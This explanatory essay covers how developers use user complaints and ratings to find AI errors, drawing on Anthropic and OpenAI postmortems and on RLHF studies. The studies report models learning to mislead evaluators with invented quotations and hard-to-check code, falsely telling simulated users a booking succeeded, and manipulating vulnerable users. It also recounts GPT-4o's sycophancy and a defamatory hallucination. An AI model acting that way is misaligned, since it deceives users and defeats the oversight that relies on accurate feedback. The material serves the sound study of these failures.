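A developer that pools thousands of complaints doesn't need to know which of them are right to notice that there are more than usual.

### Detecting a change

In the illustrative rates used earlier, users complain about 30% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones. If 10% of answers are wrong, a service that gives a million answers a day gets about 48,000 complaints a day. If a fault raises the share of wrong answers to 11%, the daily count rises to about 50,800.

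Each complaint on its own is hardly more informative than before, since the chance that it concerns a wrong answer rises only from 62.5% to 65%. The extra 2,800 complaints are much stronger evidence. If users complain independently of one another, the typical daily variation in the count is

√(n × c × (1 − c))

where n is the number of answers and c is the share that draw a complaint. Here that is about 214, so the rise is 13 times the variation expected by chance. A service with only 10,000 answers a day would get 28 extra complaints against a typical variation of 21, and nobody would notice.

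In practice, users don't complain independently, because an outage, a price rise or a popular post about the model getting worse can prompt many complaints at once. Suppose such events make the daily count vary by 5%, or 2,400 complaints. A rise of 2,800 is then hard to distinguish from normal variation. Having more users doesn't help, because this kind of variation grows in proportion to the count. But if one day's swing is unrelated to the next, the average over two weeks varies by only about 640, so the rise can be detected again. A developer may therefore need weeks of complaints to detect a small fault.

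This method works only if the number of complaints changes. A falsehood learned in training affects a model's answers from the day of release, so complaints about it are already part of the usual count. Suppose the model gives a wrong baking temperature in 10 of its million daily answers. If 30% of the users who see it object, the developer gets three complaints a day about it among 48,000. If those complaints name the claim, the developer could still find them by sorting complaints by subject, because three people a day correcting the same number is unusual. But if only 1% object, there will be one complaint every ten days, and if most users share the misconception, there may be none.

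### Three bugs in August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a case in which many complaints together led the company to real faults, though slowly. In early August 2025, some users began reporting that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic found these reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. By late August they had persisted and become more frequent, so the company investigated and found three separate bugs.

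The first, a routing error, began on 5 August and sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs, of up to a million tokens. Initially it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread requests across its servers made the error more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first message, so some people got one poor answer after another while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

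The second bug came from a faulty setting that Anthropic introduced on 25 August on servers that use Google's TPU chips. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A reply to an English question might include a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The third bug affected the step that picks the next token. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token, and it added a workaround. In late August 2025 it removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the cause. This exposed a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic reversed the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, and for Opus 3 on 12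 September after noticing user reports that fitted the bug.

Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problems users were reporting. The company says this was partly because Claude can recover from isolated mistakes, so a stray token early in an answer often didn't lower the test score. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Each bug produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the reports didn't point to a single cause. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but the company did not immediately connect them with that day's routing change.

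Better records could have made this connection easier to make. Suppose a service sends 8,000 of its million daily requests to the wrong servers, where 15% of answers are wrong instead of 10%. At the illustrative complaint rates, those answers draw 496 complaints instead of 384. The extra 112 are hard to notice in a total of 48,000. But if the developer counts complaints separately for each type of server, the rise is nearly six times the variation expected by chance. News and outages affect both groups on the same day, so comparing the groups largely removes their effect.

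In this example, about 99% of the day's complaints are about requests that the fault did not affect. Anthropic may have faced a similar situation in early August, when there was a real bug but most complaints probably had other causes. Someone who checked a few complaints at random would have found no sign of the bug.

After the incident, Anthropic said it would continuously run quality evaluations on the systems its customers use, and build tools for investigating feedback without giving up users' privacy. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones.

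### Claude Code in March and April 2026

The next spring, complaints led Anthropic to find three more faults, in Claude Code and two related products. The table is based on Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, to shorten long waits | 4 March to 7 April | Answers seemed less intelligent |
| Removal of old reasoning from sessions left idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Claude became forgetful and repetitive, and used tools oddly |
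| An instruction to keep replies short | 16 to 20 April | Code got worse |

Anthropic began looking into reports in early March. As in 2025, it found them hard to distinguish from normal variation, and at first it could not reproduce the problems in its evaluations or through its staff's own use.

Anthropic had expected some loss from the first change. In its tests, medium effort had slightly lowered intelligence and made waits much shorter, which it judged a good trade. Most users kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but they complained about the results. These complaints mainly showed how much people minded a loss that Anthropic had already measured.

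The second change contained a bug. Anthropic meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session, but the software cleared it again at every later turn. Claude therefore kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and use by the company's own staff did not catch the bug. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and confirming the cause took more than a week. Opus 4.7 later found the bug when Anthropic gave it the faulty code changes and the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

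The third change limited Claude to 25 words between tool uses and 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had found no harm in weeks of testing. During the investigation, it removed lines from Claude's instructions to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction. Complaints had prompted the search, but Anthropic needed a controlled comparison to identify this cause.

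Specific reports helped most. Anthropic credits users who sent reports through Claude Code's feedback command or posted examples online that others could reproduce. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 of her session files, containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in her analysis, but a comparison of records over time is much better evidence than an impression that Claude Code has got worse.

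InfoQ also quotes a Reddit commenter who said that a drop in quality is obvious to someone working with Claude directly, but may go unnoticed in automated work until several tasks later. So complaint counts will tend to miss errors in work that nobody is watching.

In both the 2025 and 2026 cases, the faults were in how Anthropic ran the models or built products around them, not in false beliefs the models learned in training. Anthropic could compare the bad period with a better one and reverse the change responsible. With a falsehood learned in training, there is usually no better period to compare and no such change to reverse, although complaints might rise if a new model has a false belief that the model it replaces did not.

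A rise in complaints also doesn't prove that anything has changed. The software developer Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, called one of the August 2025 faults notable because complaints about declining quality often turn out to be unfounded. He gives no examples, so it's unclear how common false alarms are. They can arise because users who have read that a model is getting worse may notice and report failures they would have ignored a week earlier. Such complaints can be sincere and even correct about individual answers without being evidence of a decline.

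### Ratings as a reward

In both Anthropic cases, people read the complaints and then looked for a cause. A developer can also train a model by rewarding it for answers that users approve of, without anyone checking the feedback. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 60% of agreeable wrong answers and 50% of unwelcome right ones. Training on those ratings makes the agreeable wrong answers more likely. People investigating a complaint can discard it if the user was mistaken, but a mistaken rating used as a reward changes the model's weights.

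OpenAI used ratings of this kind in an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update reached all users on 25 April 2025 and made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

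The update combined several changes, including fresher data, changes to memory and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI thought that user feedback had probably amplified the shift, since it can favour agreeable answers. It says that each change may have contributed, but gives no figures for the effect of the ratings alone.

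The tests before release had looked good. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. OpenAI judges these trials by measures such as ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Because these measures reflect users' approval, they were unlikely to expose a model that had become too good at winning it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at this stage and gave more weight to the users' reactions.

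User feedback also helped to expose the problem. OpenAI monitored early use and internal signals, including feedback, for two days after the release, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the model's instructions that night and started restoring the earlier version the next day. Feedback can therefore be a useful warning when people interpret it, even if it is a poor reward in training.

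OpenAI has since promised to let problems such as sycophancy and false statements block a release, even when the metrics look good. It also planned a trial stage for volunteers and new tests for sycophancy. In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That may help with flattery that users come to dislike. It should help less with false facts, because a user who never discovers the error can stay satisfied.

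### Answers that become harder to fault

The GPT-4o update mainly changed how the model treated people, so it provides little evidence about whether training on approval makes answers less accurate or errors harder to catch. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two small models of the time. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually involves training a second model to predict people's ratings, then rewarding the language model for answers the second model rates highly.

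In one task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether it worked. They could write their own tests and run the program. The researchers paid more for correct judgements.

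For the reading task, they tried one reward based on judgements of similar arguments and another based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. The table shows how often evaluators approved wrong answers before and after training, on questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

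| Task and reward | Rise in overall approval | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose while accuracy hardly improved. In the first row, the share of wrong answers that evaluators rejected or remained unsure about fell from 59% to 35%. If ordinary users react the same way, training on approval lowers the hit rate of their complaints, and the developer hears about fewer errors even though the model makes about as many as before. Wen and colleagues connect this with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target.

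After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers. In one case, it made up quotations containing economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. Its arguments also became more consistent, whereas the original model had sometimes started by defending one option and ended by defending the other. In programming, the trained model wrote code that was harder to read, and its incorrect code often passed every test an evaluator wrote.

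The programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, so carelessness doesn't explain their errors. When the researchers rewarded the models for being correct instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often, so the flaw seems to lie mainly in the reward, not in reinforcement learning itself.

The size of the effect may not carry over to current assistants. The models had about 7 billion weights, the time limits were tight, and the reading task asked the model to argue for its answer. But the evaluators were paid to look for errors, and ordinary users are usually less attentive.

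### Users who can't see the error

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings more directly, but with users simulated by other language models. They repeatedly collected ratings of Llama 3 8B's answers and trained the model towards answers rated thumbs-up and away from those rated thumbs-down.

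In one setting, a simulated user asked the model to book a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when the model admitted the failure. After training, the model often said that the booking had succeeded, because training had rewarded this claim when users couldn't tell that it was false. It also learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

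In another setting, users talked to the model as if to a therapist, and some of them rewarded it for encouraging harmful wishes such as drug use. The model learned to treat these users differently, even when they made up only 2% of users, and behaved appropriately with everyone else. A developer watching the overall ratings would see nothing wrong, and complaints would not rise either, because the harmed users were satisfied, at least for the moment.

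The researchers tried two remedies. In the first, they mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, where they made up as much as three quarters of the total in some runs. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting but improved scores on standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was. In the second, they used GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which worked better in some settings. In the booking task, the model stopped lying about bookings but learned to steer users away from making them, which was harder for the filter to detect.

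These simulations show what can happen but don't measure how often it does. Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and they acknowledge that some of the settings are unrealistic. They found similar problems in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion weights, but they did no experiments with real users. The booking result depends on fewer assumptions than the therapy result, because any user may be unable to see what a model did with a tool.

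### Later work and other remedies

More recent evidence from real conversations is less alarming, though it comes from a different kind of feedback. In 2026, Kleine Buening and colleagues trained small models on users' follow-up messages, and the models' scores on questions with fixed answers barely changed. Researchers still disagree about whether such messages make a good training signal, and the models' errors could have become more persuasive even if their test scores held steady. Measuring that would require repeating Wen and colleagues' human evaluation on a current model, before and after training on user feedback.

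The safest way to fix factual errors is probably to use feedback to choose which answers to check, then train on the results of those checks. When an answer gets a thumbs-down, a person or a system with access to outside sources would decide whether it was wrong. This limits the influence of mistaken complaints and gives the model no direct reward for pleasing users. It costs more than training on the ratings themselves, and it misses errors that nobody reports, so the developer also needs to check a random sample of other answers.

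Separating corrections from preferences would also help. Li and colleagues' method of splitting a message into parts could let a developer check "the governor is Shapiro" as a factual claim while treating "and keep it shorter" as a style preference. For questions with reliable answer keys, developers can reward accuracy directly and use approval only for style. The difficulty remains for questions without a key, including many that people ask chatbots.

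### Repairing a confirmed error

Even if a complaint is certainly right, the developer may not be able to fix the error for good. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this was true, and nobody has ever accused him of a crime. But according to the complaint that the Vienna-based privacy group noyb (2025) filed for him with the Norwegian data protection authority, the answer correctly gave his home town and the number of his sons.

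noyb based the complaint on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European data protection law. Under Article 5(1)(d), an organisation that processes personal data must keep them accurate and take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune its model, meaning train it further, so that it gives accurate results about Holmen. It also asked for temporary limits on the processing of his data and suggested a fine.

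Holmen first contacted OpenAI, but noyb says the company sent a standard reply that did not address his request. OpenAI warns in its published terms that output "may not always be accurate" and may not reflect real people or facts, which noyb treats as an admission that the model cannot meet the accuracy principle. TRT World's *ChatGPT cooks up 'horror story', faces complaint* reports that noyb had already filed a complaint in Austria in 2024, claiming that ChatGPT invents wrong answers that OpenAI cannot correct.

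By the time noyb filed the Norwegian complaint, ChatGPT could search the web and, by noyb's account, no longer called Holmen a murderer. noyb argues that the false information is still in the system. This is plainly true of the saved conversation but less clear for the model's weights, because the complaint describes only one answer. If the model had only a few details about Holmen's life, it may have made up the story on the spot, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Adam Kalai's birthday. Asking the same question many times with search switched off would help show whether the model was guessing or had learned the story.

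If the model learned the story, further training would have to weaken it, and the developer would need to test many wordings of the question to check that it was gone. If the model was guessing, there is no particular falsehood to remove, and the model could invent something else about Holmen or about another person. It would then be better to train it to respond that it has no reliable information about people it doesn't recognise, which would also protect people who have never complained.

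Other measures, such as web search and name filters, leave the model's weights unchanged. A web search is less likely to find reliable information about a private person than about a politician. A filter on Holmen's name could block the false story, but it might also block accurate answers about him and others with the same name. It would not prevent false stories about people with other names.

It is also legally unclear whether the accuracy principle applies at all. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, argues that whether an invented statement about an identifiable person is personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. The answer about Holmen seems to have been presented as fact, since it read like a news summary and included real details. Jansen also describes false outputs of this kind as new information rather than copies of errors in the training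 data. That fits the possibility that ChatGPT was guessing about Holmen, though models sometimes repeat errors from their training text.

Neither complaint has produced a decision, so no authority has ruled in either case on whether a web search, a filter or further training would count as a reasonable step. noyb had wanted Norway to handle Holmen's case, arguing that OpenAI's Irish office had no real power over the model, but by 30 June 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission had become the lead authority. noyb still listed the case as pending 20 months after filing. In the Austrian case, the local authority concluded in September 2024 that it did not have sole jurisdiction, and the Irish commission passed the complaint to one of its complaint-handling units in January 2025, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence*, a later list, still showed that case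 as pending after two years and five months.
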